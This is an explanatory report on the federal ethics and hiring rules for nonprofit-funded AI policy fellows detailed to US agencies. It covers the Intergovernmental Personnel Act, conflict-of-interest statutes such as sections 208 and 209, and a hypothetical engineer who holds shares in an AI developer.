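# Ethics rules for philanthropy-funded AI fellows and detailees in US federal agencies

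## Who the fellows are and who pays them

Nonprofit organizations, not the government, pay some of the people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) in US federal agencies. These people, usually called fellows, work alongside agency staff for a year or two, assessing AI models, writing briefing papers and helping to draft policy. The nonprofits raise their money from foundations, individual donors or companies. Some of those donors have firm views on how the government should handle AI, and some own part of a company that builds it. Federal law allows this arrangement but sets rules on who may pay fellows, which subjects they may work on, what they must disclose and what they may do after they leave.

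An agency can bring in a fellow under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law that lets agencies exchange staff temporarily with outside organizations. Under the act's regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, these organizations include state, local and tribal governments, universities and "other eligible organizations", which include certain nonprofits. A detailee is someone who works in an agency under the act while still employed by an outside organization.

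### The chain of money and authority

A placement involves a funder, a sending organization, a fellow and a host agency. The funder gives money to the sending organization, a nonprofit that employs the fellow, pays her and assigns her to the agency. The agency gives her a supervisor and her tasks, so her employer pays for work it does not direct. For example, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in Washington, provides the salary and benefits, while the host organization fully supervises and directs the work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

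A fellowship's funder can have funders of its own. Horizon's first backer was Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to the announcement of the new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A fellow in a federal agency may thus be four or five steps removed from the person whose fortune pays her salary.

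People disagree about how much that distance matters. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that fellows should not work on policies in which their funding organization has an interest. He was discussing fellows in Congress, but his objection also applies to those in agencies. Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum, and that the host organization alone directs a fellow's work. Federal ethics rules apply to particular ties and tasks, so they do not settle the general disagreement.

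### Why agencies take them

Agencies take fellows mainly because they lack staff who understand AI. In 2026 the White House gave several agencies new duties on AI security. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a Horizon Institute for Public Service guide for people considering such work, put the AI staff of some of these agencies at a small handful of full-time employees, "if that". One more expert can noticeably expand what an office that small can do. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, had lost about a third of its staff in a year by the time it became jointly responsible for a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities.

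Ordinary hiring does not fill the gap quickly. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluator's case for donating to Horizon, describes federal hiring as slow and hard to navigate, and federal pay as far below what technologists earn in private firms. It also reports that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. Both organizations have an interest in making the shortage look severe, since Horizon recruits fellows and Founders Pledge raises money for them. But the government has acted on the same concerns. Its central personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), is recruiting about 1,000 technologists for limited terms of federal service through a program called US Tech Force.

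Pay limits are a large part of the problem. No grade of the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar civil servants, reaches $250,000, and an experienced AI engineer can earn more than that in industry. The General Schedule does not limit what a nonprofit can pay, but Horizon at first chose to pay modestly. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, interviewed for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), wanted fellows who would later accept a government salary and thought high stipends would attract people who would not. Most fellows then received $105,000.

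While recruiting for a Georgetown University think tank, Zwetsloot also met many technical people whom he considered risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. A fellowship lowers that risk for an agency, because the nonprofit selects and trains the fellow and the agency can see the fellow's work before offering a job. Zwetsloot did not consider fellowships a permanent solution, saying that government needs the expertise in-house and that the programs are too small to supply it.

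### Programs that place people in agencies

Horizon's main program began in 2022 as Coefficient Giving's Technology Policy Fellowship. Coefficient Giving placed 15 people in the first class, ten of them at think tanks, two in Congress and three in the executive branch. One of those three, Lisa Einstein at CISA, was an AI fellow. The other two worked on biosecurity, at the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. There was no separate nonprofit that first year, so Coefficient Giving recommended grants to the individual fellows and to some of their hosts. Zwetsloot ran the project from inside the grant-maker because he did not yet have a charity. After one cycle, he set up Horizon as an independent organization with several funders. The terms carried over almost unchanged. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for the second class, already offered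 executive branch fellows $105,000 for 12 months with a possible second year.

The program has grown a good deal since. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship*, a job advertisement, lists more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 being trained and placed in 2026. Those totals include placements in Congress and think tanks, so they overstate the number of people in agencies. Applicants for 2027 choose an executive branch, congressional or think tank track. Fellows earn $130,000. Senior fellows, a level Horizon has just introduced for people with about 12 years' experience, earn $190,000 or more. Fellows at both levels also get $17,000 each toward benefits. Junior fellows earn $78,000 and can go only to think tanks.

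Past hosts in the executive branch include the Departments of Commerce and State, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the White House. The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon uses the IPA to pay fellows in government. It also described a fellow who worked close to contested policy, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls. He studied whether those controls could reduce risks from AI combined with biology, and later received an offer to continue in government.

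In the summer of 2026 Horizon added the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which serves only executive branch offices. Its fellows work on AI security and are expected to be useful from the first day, so Horizon looks for people with a record in cybersecurity, machine learning, biosecurity or China policy, and encourages former officials to apply. The pay is much higher than in the regular program. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to $200,000 or more for fellows with roughly two to six years' experience, and salaries that start at $250,000 for senior fellows with ten to fifteen years, plus a benefits stipend for both. This differs greatly from Zwetsloot's reasoning in 2023. A senior fellow would have to take a pay cut to stay on as an ordinary civil servant.

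The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *The “AI for Science” opportunity* describes a third Horizon program, which sends AI specialists to the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on the Genesis Mission, the department's effort to speed up science with AI. Outside operators run the laboratories, so a fellow there does not necessarily work inside a federal agency.

Another sending organization, TechCongress, ran an "AI Safety Fellowship" in 2024 that offered $190,000 for 12 months and named Commerce, State, Homeland Security and Energy as possible hosts. TechCongress normally places technologists in Congress, and its *Where They're Serving* announcement for 2026 shows all 15 of its regular fellows there. The 2024 program was its first in the executive branch, and TechCongress promised not to repeat the program. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given agencies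 a long list of tasks, and TechCongress wanted to help with them and show that agencies should hire such experts themselves.

TechCongress' *AI Safety Fellowship* description called for a fellow to advise agency leaders and help assess AI models, but also to write about the experience and represent TechCongress at meetings and events, so she would have had duties to her sending organization while she served the agency. A later version, TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship*, required each fellow to obey the laws and conduct standards that bind federal employees, and to sign a statement that she had no disqualifying conflict of interest. A sending organization's own conflict check supplements the government's and cannot replace it.

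The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organization that atomic scientists founded in 1945, places specialists in agencies through its Impact Fellowship. FAS covers all or part of each fellow's cost and uses hiring powers that the agencies already have, according to its *People are Policy*. Fellows work on AI among other subjects, such as wildfire and housing. The first Impact Fellow in federal service, John Whitmer, examined whether AI could score a national school test for the Education Department, as he recalled in FAS's *I’ve always been around people who make a living by caring*.

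The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a broader program for scientists and engineers, the Science & Technology Policy Fellowships. The State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology* listing includes AI among the possible subjects. For 2026–27, AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists program staff for host agencies including Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, State and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency responsible for technical standards. AAAS's AI-specific cohort, however, serves in the legislative branch, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

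### Programs that only train

Several programs with similar names do not place anyone in an agency. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has an AI safety fellowship that is easy to confuse with the one TechCongress ran. Under the 2025 terms, its participants are part-time FAS affiliates for six months and develop policy proposals from outside government (FAS, *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*). The latest round drew 3,700 applicants, according to FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). For 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, advertised three months of mentored work with a stipend of $15,000 or $22,000. Horizon's Career Accelerator helps people move into AI policy, but La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) directs anyone who mainly wants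 a full-time placement to the Horizon Fellowship.

The ethics rules that apply to a fellow depend on where she works. Someone who writes proposals at a nonprofit is a private citizen and can lobby for her funder's preferred policy. Once she is detailed to an agency, federal ethics rules apply to her. OPM told agencies in an older guide, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, that federal conflict-of-interest laws cover people on IPA assignments and that the agency must inform them of the laws that bind federal employees. Fellows in Congress are subject to the separate ethics rules of the House and Senate.

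### The rules and the people who apply them

A fellow in an agency has to obey both administrative rules and the criminal conflict-of-interest statutes in title 18 of the US Code. Section 208 forbids employees to take part in government matters that affect their own financial interests. Section 209 generally forbids outside sources to pay executive branch employees for their government work, which is a problem for a program that relies on outside pay. The Justice Department can prosecute violations of these statutes, and a conviction can bring a prison sentence.

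The Standards of Conduct are regulations that deal with gifts, misuse of a government position, and situations in which a reasonable person would doubt an employee's impartiality even though she has no money at stake. An employee who breaks only the Standards faces discipline from her agency, up to dismissal, but no criminal charge. The same act can break both a statute and the Standards.

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) writes the Standards and interprets the ethics rules for the whole executive branch, but it does not supervise individual fellows. The agency ethics official does that, and also advises the agency's staff and reviews their financial disclosure forms. A fellow who is unsure whether she may join a meeting should ask this official first.

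Many of the answers depend on whether the work is a "particular matter", meaning a government decision or action that focuses on specific parties or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. A contract with one chipmaker is a particular matter, and so is a regulation that applies only to the handful of companies that build the largest AI models. A national strategy for teaching children about AI is broad policy and falls outside the term. When an employee has a conflict in a particular matter, the usual remedy is recusal, which means that somebody else does the work and she takes no part in it, including by voting, drafting, advising or sitting in on the discussion.

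### An invented fellow

The rules are easier to follow with one set of facts. Suppose an engineer takes a placement in an office at the Commerce Department that tests AI models. (Commerce has a real office of this kind, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers.) Her circumstances are these:

- She used to work for L, a private company that develops AI models, and she still holds $30,000 of its shares. No stock exchange trades them.
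- N, a nonprofit, is her employer and pays her $185,000.
- N details her to the Commerce office full time for 12 months. Commerce reimburses N for none of her pay.
- N receives 40% of its money from F, a foundation.
- F's main donor holds a stake in L.

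## Choosing the legal route into the agency

Two people doing the same work in the same federal office can be subject to different ethics rules, depending on the legal route each took into the agency. A fellow whom a nonprofit details to the agency under the IPA must obey the criminal conflict-of-interest statutes, even though she draws no government salary. Almost none of those statutes apply to an engineer who works for a contractor. The agency chooses the route, and the IPA is the natural choice for a fellow who stays on a nonprofit's payroll.

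### Which bodies can take part

Only a "Federal agency" can receive people under the act. The U.S. Code defines that term as "an Executive agency, military department, a court of the United States" and several named bodies. Those in the legislative branch are the Library of Congress, the Botanic Garden, the Government Publishing Office, the Congressional Budget Office, the Office of the Architect of the Capitol and the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995. The House and the Senate are not on the list. OPM may add "other similar agencies of the legislative and judicial branches", but a senator's office has little in common with the legislative bodies listed. Fellows in congressional offices therefore need another legal basis. The Commerce Department is an executive agency, so it can use the act for the hypothetical engineer.

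Besides governments and universities, the sender can be an "other organization". Congress used this term for groups that represent governments, associations of public officials, federally funded research and development centers (institutes that outside operators run for the government) and some nonprofits. Companies and individual donors do not qualify. An ineligible funder has to work through an eligible organization. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, did this with a nonprofit.

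### Finding work of mutual concern

The agency first considers the work to be done, because under the U.S. Code the agency head may arrange an assignment only "for work of mutual concern" to the agency and the sending organization, and must determine that it will benefit both. The sending organization must request or agree to the assignment, and the employee must consent.

According to OPM's guidance to agencies, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, agency managers are supposed to initiate the assignment. OPM considers it contrary to the spirit of the program to arrange an assignment to serve the employee's personal interests or to get around a limit on staff numbers. Fellowships, however, tend to start with someone who wants to work in government and applies to a nonprofit, which selects her and then looks for a host. An agency can stay within the guidance by writing down the task before it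 considers the candidate. The Commerce office might need someone to build tests of AI models' hacking skills, and N might want staff who have done such work.

The mutual benefit rule can conflict with section 208. The agency has to find that the assignment benefits N, but section 208 may require the engineer to stay out of work that affects N's finances. The two rules are compatible when N gains experience or advances its charitable mission, but they conflict when N also wants a grant or contract from the host agency. *Overview of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act*, part of a 2020 law journal article, describes this problem at research centers that are the only body able to do a piece of work. The agency needs to discuss the work with the center, but the center's employee on assignment at the agency may not take part.

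OPM also advises agencies that whichever side benefits more from a placement should bear the larger share of its cost, with exceptions when an organization cannot afford its share. N pays all of the engineer's salary. Read literally, the advice implies that N gains more from the placement than Commerce does, or that Commerce cannot afford to pay. The agency may accept a free fellow in either case, but it should be able to explain which one applies.

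### Certifying the nonprofit

Before it signs an agreement, the agency must certify that the nonprofit is an "other organization". The nonprofit must show that one of its principal functions is providing advice, research, education or development services to governments or universities "concerned with public management". The regulations in the eCFR require it to submit its articles of incorporation, its bylaws, a statement of its nonprofit status from the Internal Revenue Service and any other evidence of that function. Research centers on a list kept by the National Science Foundation do not need to be certified.

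Tax status alone does not make an organization eligible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resouces for Federal Managers* (2023), a guide for agency staff, too broadly describes the eligible organizations as "namely 501(c)3 nonprofits", meaning tax-exempt charities. An agency that relied on this description could certify a charity that has never served a government.

Whether an AI fellowship nonprofit passes the test is debatable, because neither the act nor OPM's regulations define "public management." In the nonprofit's favor, training people for agencies is a kind of educational service to government, and a shortage of technical staff is a management problem. The service also has to be only one of the nonprofit's principal functions. The argument against it is that the nonprofit mainly serves the fellows, whose careers it launches, and that AI expertise has little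 to do with how governments are managed.

OPM's guidance favors the looser reading. In it, OPM asks for information on the organization's activities "as they relate to the public management concerns of governments or universities". A nonprofit that mainly trains and places agency staff has a good case under that wording. An advocacy group that runs a small fellowship on the side would find it hard to present service to governments as a principal function, so its case is weaker.

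Each agency decides for itself whether to certify a nonprofit for IPA agreements. OPM made these decisions until 1997, when revised regulations gave the job to the agencies. A certification is permanent, and any other agency may accept it or ask for the documents again, so one lenient decision can make a nonprofit eligible across the government. A nonprofit that an agency turns down can ask OPM to reconsider, but the regulations give nobody the right to contest an approval. The required documents do not include a list of donors, and a nonprofit does not have to reapply when its funders change. OPM posts a list of organizations with IPA agreements, but it dates from fiscal year 2010, long before the present AI fellowships existed.

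### Checking that the fellow holds a career position

The fellow must also have worked for the sender for at least 90 days "in a career position", and OPM counts those days up to the date of the agreement. If N hired the engineer on March 1, the parties should not sign the agreement before May 30. N could train her in the meantime.

It is less clear whether a fellow holds a career position at all, because OPM has not defined the term for nonprofits. Many fellows get a job at the nonprofit only because of the placement, and only for as long as it lasts. OPM excludes students who work as research or teaching assistants or in "similar temporary positions", and it excludes government employees on temporary or term appointments. A fellow on a 12-month contract closely resembles these excluded workers. OPM also wants the agreement to guarantee that the employee can return to her old job, or to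 one with comparable pay, duties and seniority, but a fellow whose job ends with her placement has no job to return to.

The regulation requires staff from every sending organization to hold a career position. OPM's exclusion of term staff mentions only federal, state and local employees, so a nonprofit could argue that its own term staff are eligible, but it would be odd to reject a state's one-year hire and accept a charity's. N would have a stronger case if it hired the engineer as a permanent employee with real work waiting for her.

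That solution does not suit a program that hopes its fellows will stay in government. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent appointments to people on IPA assignments and not to use the program "to facilitate career changes". Horizon set its early stipends with a later government salary in mind, and the Washington Examiner reported that Horizon's fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security received an offer to continue. OPM's advice on job offers is guidance, so a single offer breaks no statute, but an agency that regularly hired its fellows would have trouble arguing that it was borrowing them.

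### Signing the agreement

The agency, the nonprofit and the fellow must all sign a written agreement before the assignment begins. Among other things, OPM wants it to cover:

- the fellow's duties, supervisor and salary
- the goals of the assignment and how each organization will benefit
- how the two organizations will share the costs
- how the federal conflict-of-interest laws apply
- how the fellow will use her new skills when she returns.

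Most agencies use a standard form, the OF-69, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The form, which dates from 1989, includes statements that someone has reviewed the conflict-of-interest laws with the employee and told her which conduct rules apply. It has space to record what each side will pay, but not who funds the sending organization. An agency can use its own form instead, so one that wants to know about funders could add a question about them.

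The agency's personnel office and lawyers usually review the draft agreement. The agency ethics official should also see it, because a fellow's duties are easiest to change before she starts. If the engineer's draft includes testing L's models, for example, the official can ask the office to give her another company's models to test.

This order is not always followed. According to *Overview of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act*, many people start work at the agency before their assignment officially begins, and before anyone has trained them in the ethics rules or settled their role. They are not yet detailees, so the statutes that come with a detail do not yet bind them, although they may already be reading internal documents.

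The agency also has to keep the agreement accurate. If Commerce moved the engineer from testing models to drafting export policy, it would have to record the change as a modification to the agreement. A careful agency would repeat the conflict check at the same time.

### How long it lasts and who can end it

An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more if the parties agree. After four continuous years, the fellow must return to her employer for at least 12 months before another assignment. A break of 60 days or less does not interrupt the four years. A lifetime limit of six years applies only to federal employees whom agencies send to outside organizations, so a nonprofit's employee could in principle alternate between four years in government and one year at the nonprofit for her whole career.

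The agency or the nonprofit can end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible. The assignment also ends automatically if the fellow stops being the nonprofit's employee. N could therefore remove the engineer from Commerce by dismissing her, even if Commerce directs all her work and her supervisor there is satisfied with it.

OPM can order an agency to end an assignment that violates the act or the regulations. This power is the main safeguard against a doubtful certification or a fellow without a career position. But OPM does not approve assignments in advance, and since 1997 agencies have not had to send it their agreements, although the OF-69 still includes an instruction to mail two copies within 30 days. OPM can ask for reports and review how an agency runs its program. It also promotes the program, and complains in the same guidance that agencies underuse it.

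The Energy Department's laboratories can send their contractor employees to other parts of government under the IPA or on other details. The department's notice *PF 2026-13 Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval* (December 17, 2025) requires the Office of the Secretary to approve any assignment to the White House, the rest of the Executive Office of the President or Congress, regardless of its length or who pays. The office must also approve an assignment to another federal agency if the laboratory covers more than 20% of the cost.

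The approval requirement is older than the notice, which changed the procedure. The program that sponsors the assignment now fills in a form and sends it to the division responsible for contractor personnel policy. After the division reviews it, the signed request goes through the department's electronic routing system to the Secretary's office. Laboratories spend federal money, so the 20% threshold probably has as much to do with the budget as with influence. Still, it means a laboratory's payment triggers a second, high-level review. The IPA regulations contain no similar check for N, which pays 100%.

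### Detail or appointment

The IPA allows two forms of assignment. Under an appointment, the agency hires the person temporarily without the usual competition and pays her on the federal scale. The law then treats her as a federal employee for nearly all purposes other than retirement and insurance benefits. Under a detail, she remains the nonprofit's employee, keeps its benefits and takes leave under its rules. The agency owes her pay only if her salary is below the federal rate for the duties, and then it owes only the difference. Under either form, she may lead a project and assign work, but OPM does not let her rate or discipline federal staff.

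Details are far more common than appointments, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They also suit philanthropy better. An appointed fellow would draw a government salary, and any philanthropic money added to it would look like the salary supplementation that section 209 forbids.

Congress listed the laws under which a detailee counts as an employee of the host agency in section 3374(c)(2) of title 5 of the U.S. Code:

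| Provision | Subject |
|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 203 and 205 | Representing others before the government, for pay (203) or even without it (205) |
| 18 U.S.C. 207 | Representing others before the government after leaving |
| 18 U.S.C. 208 | Taking part in matters that affect one's own or an imputed financial interest |
| 18 U.S.C. 209 | Outside pay for government work |
| 18 U.S.C. 602, 603, 606 and 607 | Political contributions, including pressure on colleagues to give |
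| 18 U.S.C. 643 and 654 | Failing to account for public money; taking other people's property |
| 18 U.S.C. 1905 | Disclosing confidential information |
| 18 U.S.C. 1913 | Lobbying with money that Congress appropriated |
| 5 U.S.C. chapter 73 | Suitability, security and conduct, including political activity |
| 5 U.S.C. chapter 131 | The Ethics in Government Act, including financial disclosure |
| 41 U.S.C. chapter 21 | Protecting bids and other confidential contracting information |
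| 31 U.S.C. 1343, 1344 and 1349(b) | Use of government vehicles and aircraft |
| Federal Tort Claims Act and similar laws | The government's liability for harm that its employees cause at work |

The bribery statute, section 201, already covers anyone who acts for the government in an official function, though it is not on the list. The summary of title 18 provisions in OPM's guidance to agencies omits section 207. An agency that copied the summary into its agreement would not warn the fellow about section 207's limits on what she may do after she leaves.

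In December 2001, Congress added the Ethics in Government Act and the contracting law to the list of laws that apply to detailees, which settled that detailees can be required to file financial disclosures. It remained somewhat unclear whether the Standards of Conduct also applied, because their definition of "employee" did not mention people on detail from outside the government. The Office of Government Ethics' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* (2006), which took effect that September, added these detailees to the definition. Only two people, both agency ethics officials, commented on the proposal, and neither objected.

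The 2006 rule left one difference between detailees and appointed staff. Some agencies have their own ethics regulations that go beyond the Standards, for example by forbidding employees to own shares in companies the agency regulates. These rules bind a detailee only if they expressly cover detailees. At an agency whose share ban does not mention detailees, an appointed engineer would have to sell her $30,000 of L's shares, but a detailed one could keep them. Section 208 would still keep the detailed engineer out of particular matters that affect L's value, unless an exemption or a waiver applied. *Overview of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act* concludes that the choice between detail and appointment makes no practical difference because the same ethics rules apply, which is nearly right except where an agency has extra rules that do not cover detailees.

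### Other routes

An agency that cannot or does not want to use the IPA has several alternatives. The table compares them by who pays and by which of the five main conflict-of-interest statutes (sections 203, 205, 207, 208 and 209) apply.

| Route | Who pays | Which conflict statutes bind |
|---|---|---|
| IPA detail | Sending organization, agency or both | All five |
| IPA appointment | Agency | All five |
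| Other temporary federal appointment | Agency | All five |
| Agency-run fellowship | Agency, or an outside body if an exception to section 209 applies | All five, subject to that exception |
| Special government employee | Agency, an outside body or nobody | 207 and 208; narrower versions of 203 and 205; not 209 |
| Unpaid consultant | Nobody, or an outside body | With an appointment, all but 209, and often the lighter rules for special government employees; without one, none |
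| Exchange with a company | Usually the company | At the Defense Department's main program, all but 207; under older technology exchange laws, all five |
| Contractor | The contractor, from what the agency pays it | None in ordinary cases; contracting rules apply instead |

Agencies often set up fellowships through Schedule A(r), which lets them hire fellows and people on industry exchanges for up to four years without ordinary competition. The Federation of American Scientists offers agencies a model agreement for such programs, under which the outside organization pays the whole salary and the fellow is subject to every law that governs federal employees, including the ethics laws. One of those laws is section 209, but the agreement does not identify the exception that would make the outside salary legal. The agreement also gives the outside organization a say in who supervises the fellow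 and lets it request an evaluation of the fellow's performance. An agency worried about a funder's influence might want to remove both terms.

*Conflict of Interest Statues*, the Federal Labor Relations Authority's copy of the law, defines a special government employee as someone who serves for no more than 130 days in any 365, "with or without compensation". This status suits an adviser who comes in two days a week. The engineer will work full time for a year, about 250 working days, so Commerce could not properly use it for her.

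An agency needs separate legal authority, from a statute or an appropriation, to use consultants, who serve for up to a year or intermittently. A nonprofit or company can keep paying a consultant while she advises the agency, even if the government pays her nothing. Most of the conflict-of-interest statutes apply to her if the agency formally appoints her, but none apply to an outsider who only gives her opinion at a meeting, because she is not an employee. The risk arises when someone without an appointment begins to attend internal meetings and take assignments like a member of staff.

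Companies cannot send people under the IPA, but Congress has created separate exchanges for them. The Defense Department's is the most developed. According to PolicyRisk's *Public-private Talent Exchange*, a copy of the statute with its amendments, the company must keep paying its employee and may not pass the cost on to the government through a contract. The employee may not do "inherently governmental" work, meaning decisions that only government officials should make. She also may not see trade secrets or other nonpublic information of commercial value to her employer.

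If L could send the engineer to the Defense Department directly, the law would keep her away from government decisions and from information useful to L. The IPA has no such limits for nonprofit staff, so N can send her to Commerce with money that comes partly from an investor in L, and only the general ethics rules apply. However, the company's employee now has more freedom to contact the government after an assignment, because Congress removed section 207 from the Defense exchange in December 2025. That section's limits on such contact no longer apply to her through the program, but they still apply to a nonprofit's detailee.

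Other exchange programs have their own terms. Under the U.S. Code, an older law on exchanges of information technology staff lets the company keep paying its employee and applies all five conflict statutes. A similar Defense Department program applies the same five, but no assignment under it may begin after December 31, 2026, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places Appendix 2* (2021), a table by a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, matches exchange programs with the ethics statutes that apply to them, which vary by program.

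The ethics rules for employees apply least to contractors. The government deals with contractors' conflicts mainly through contracting rules on "organizational conflicts of interest", which concern the firm more than the individual. A firm has such a conflict if it helps write the requirements for a contract it could win, has to judge its own work, or gets inside information its competitors lack. These rules would stop a contractor from evaluating its own AI model for Commerce, but they were not written to address an engineer's shares in L.

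### Company technologists on the federal payroll

The government has also built a route for company staff that avoids outside salaries. In December 2025, OPM announced US Tech Force, a program that recruits technologists for one to two years. Agencies hire and pay these recruits as federal employees, so all the usual conflict statutes apply, as the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, explains in *US Tech Force*. Roughly 30 companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to take part. They can nominate employees, who then take unpaid leave or resign.

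People on leave from a company still have a job there and often own shares in it. Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) reported that Tech Force participants would not have to sell their stock. Many also receive part of their pay as stock, in installments over several years. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) that installments awarded before government service can generally continue without breaking section 209. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, welcomed the opinion in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026) as binding on the whole executive branch. He also pointed to NASA Force, a similar program for aerospace engineers, and promised further exchanges.

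The opinion rests on assumptions that may not fit everyone in the program. OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that participants would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their company. OPM also described them as fairly junior people working on separate technology projects, with no role in making policy. But Tech Force needs experienced managers to lead its teams, and it planned to draw most of them from the partner companies. These managers have more stock and more influence over what a team builds or buys.

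Kupor told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that OPM would not put a former company employee in a position to make a purchasing decision, and that the benefits of outside experience justified "some modicum of risk". Recusal may be a greater burden on an agency than his comments suggest, because an engineer on leave from a company whose software runs throughout the agency might have to recuse herself from much of the work she came to do. The Justice Department suggested that a company with unusually strong ties to an agency might avoid sending its employees there, but it did not consider this legally necessary.

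## Paying the fellow lawfully

Section 209 of title 18 makes it a federal crime for anyone but the government to pay an executive branch employee for her government work, and for her to accept the money. An AI fellow on detail gets her whole salary from a nonprofit, and the IPA expressly applies section 209 to her. Her salary is still lawful because the IPA also lets the sending organization pay it. That permission does not extend to other payers, and it covers some of the usual fellowship extras better than others.

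### What section 209 forbids

Under *18 U.S.C. § 209*, as reproduced by OpenJurist, a payment is illegal if it is a salary or adds to one, compensates someone for services as an officer or employee of the executive branch, and comes from a source other than the federal government or the treasury of a state, county or municipality. The payer and the recipient are both liable, even if the payer wants nothing in return. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is willful, according to GovInfo.

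In Crandon v. United States (1990, available on Justia), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers only payments made while the recipient is a government employee. Boeing had paid five executives a total of $485,000 as they left for government jobs, and the Court found no violation because none of them had started yet. It also warned that good faith, full disclosure and excellent work do not excuse a prohibited payment, so a fellow cannot make an unlawful payment lawful by telling her agency about it.

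The Court took its explanation of the ban's purpose from a 1960 report by a New York City bar committee. In that report, the concerns were that an outside payer can threaten to cut off the employee's income, that the employee may favor the payer even without a threat, and that colleagues and the public will suspect the arrangement. All three apply to a fellow whose nonprofit pays her while she is detailed to an agency, but Congress allowed such details anyway.

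A payment is illegal only if it is also intended as compensation for government work. In the leading case, the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, sent an Interior Department economist a check for $383,600 in 1998. It labeled the check a public service award for his work to expose oil companies' underpayment of royalties. A jury found both the group and the economist liable. The D.C. Circuit reversed in *United States of America v. Project on Government Oversight* (2010) because the trial judge had not required the jury to find an intent to compensate him for government work. The court gave the example of a parent who sends monthly checks to a child who works in government. The checks are legal if the parent means to help with the rent, but not if the parent means to supplement a low government salary. The case went back to the trial judge, who was still dealing with it in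 March 2012 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *U.S. v. Project on Government Oversight*, 2012).

### Why the nonprofit may pay

The IPA's provisions on pay seem to contradict each other. The U.S. Code lets an agency take a detailee "with or without reimbursement" of her employer, so the employer may bear the whole cost. The same subsection makes her a federal employee for purposes of section 209.

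The contradiction is partly historical. According to the 2020 American Bar Association law journal article, the act at first served only state and local governments. Section 209 exempts money from their treasuries, so a state could pay its engineer during a detail, but a company could not add to her salary. Congress later extended the program to nonprofits, and the act, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *Title 5*, treats their employees "in the same way" as state employees. But a nonprofit does not pay from a state treasury, so its payments need another justification.

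The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) reports informal advice from the Justice Department that section 209 cannot forbid what the IPA authorizes. The advice is persuasive because otherwise every unreimbursed detail from a nonprofit would be a crime, even though Congress authorized agencies to take part in these details. Courts also resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, as the Supreme Court was prepared to do in Crandon. The Office of Legal Counsel's published opinion *Applicability of the Post-Employment Restrictions of 18 U.S.C. § 207(c) to Assignees* (2000) assumes that outside employers pay detailees and that agencies may reimburse all or part of the cost. However, it concerns what people may do after an assignment, so it supports the practice only indirectly.

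A reasonable counterargument is that a program's own statute is not enough to authorize outside pay. In 2002 Congress added an exception to section 209 so that company staff on one exchange program could keep their company pay, which would have been unnecessary if the program's statute were enough. Congress has never added an exception for the IPA. But the law behind the Defense Department's main exchange weakens this argument, because it requires the company to keep paying its employee and also applies section 209 to that employee. Congress evidently thought the pay requirement and section 209 were compatible, with section 209 blocking payments from anyone other than the employer.

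Informal advice does not bind a court, and the D.C. Circuit noted that it need not defer even to the Office of Legal Counsel's views. Still, a prosecutor would struggle to convict a fellow for accepting a salary that a federal agency had agreed to in writing. The legal basis for paying an ordinary salary under a valid agreement is firm. It is weaker if the agency should not have certified the nonprofit or if the fellow never held a career position, because the IPA may then not authorize the assignment at all. Her lawyer could argue that an invalid detail does not make her a federal employee under section 209 either, but it would be better not to have to rely on that argument.

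### Other exceptions

Fellowships that use another route into the agency need a different exception:

| Exception to section 209 | Fellowship that could use it |
|---|---|
| Money from a state, county or municipal treasury | A state agency lends an engineer and keeps paying her |
| Special government employees | A nonprofit or company keeps paying a part-time adviser who serves no more than 130 days a year |
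| Employees who serve without compensation | A nonprofit pays a fellow who has an unpaid federal appointment |
| Company staff on exchanges under chapter 37 of title 5 | A company lends a technologist and keeps paying her |

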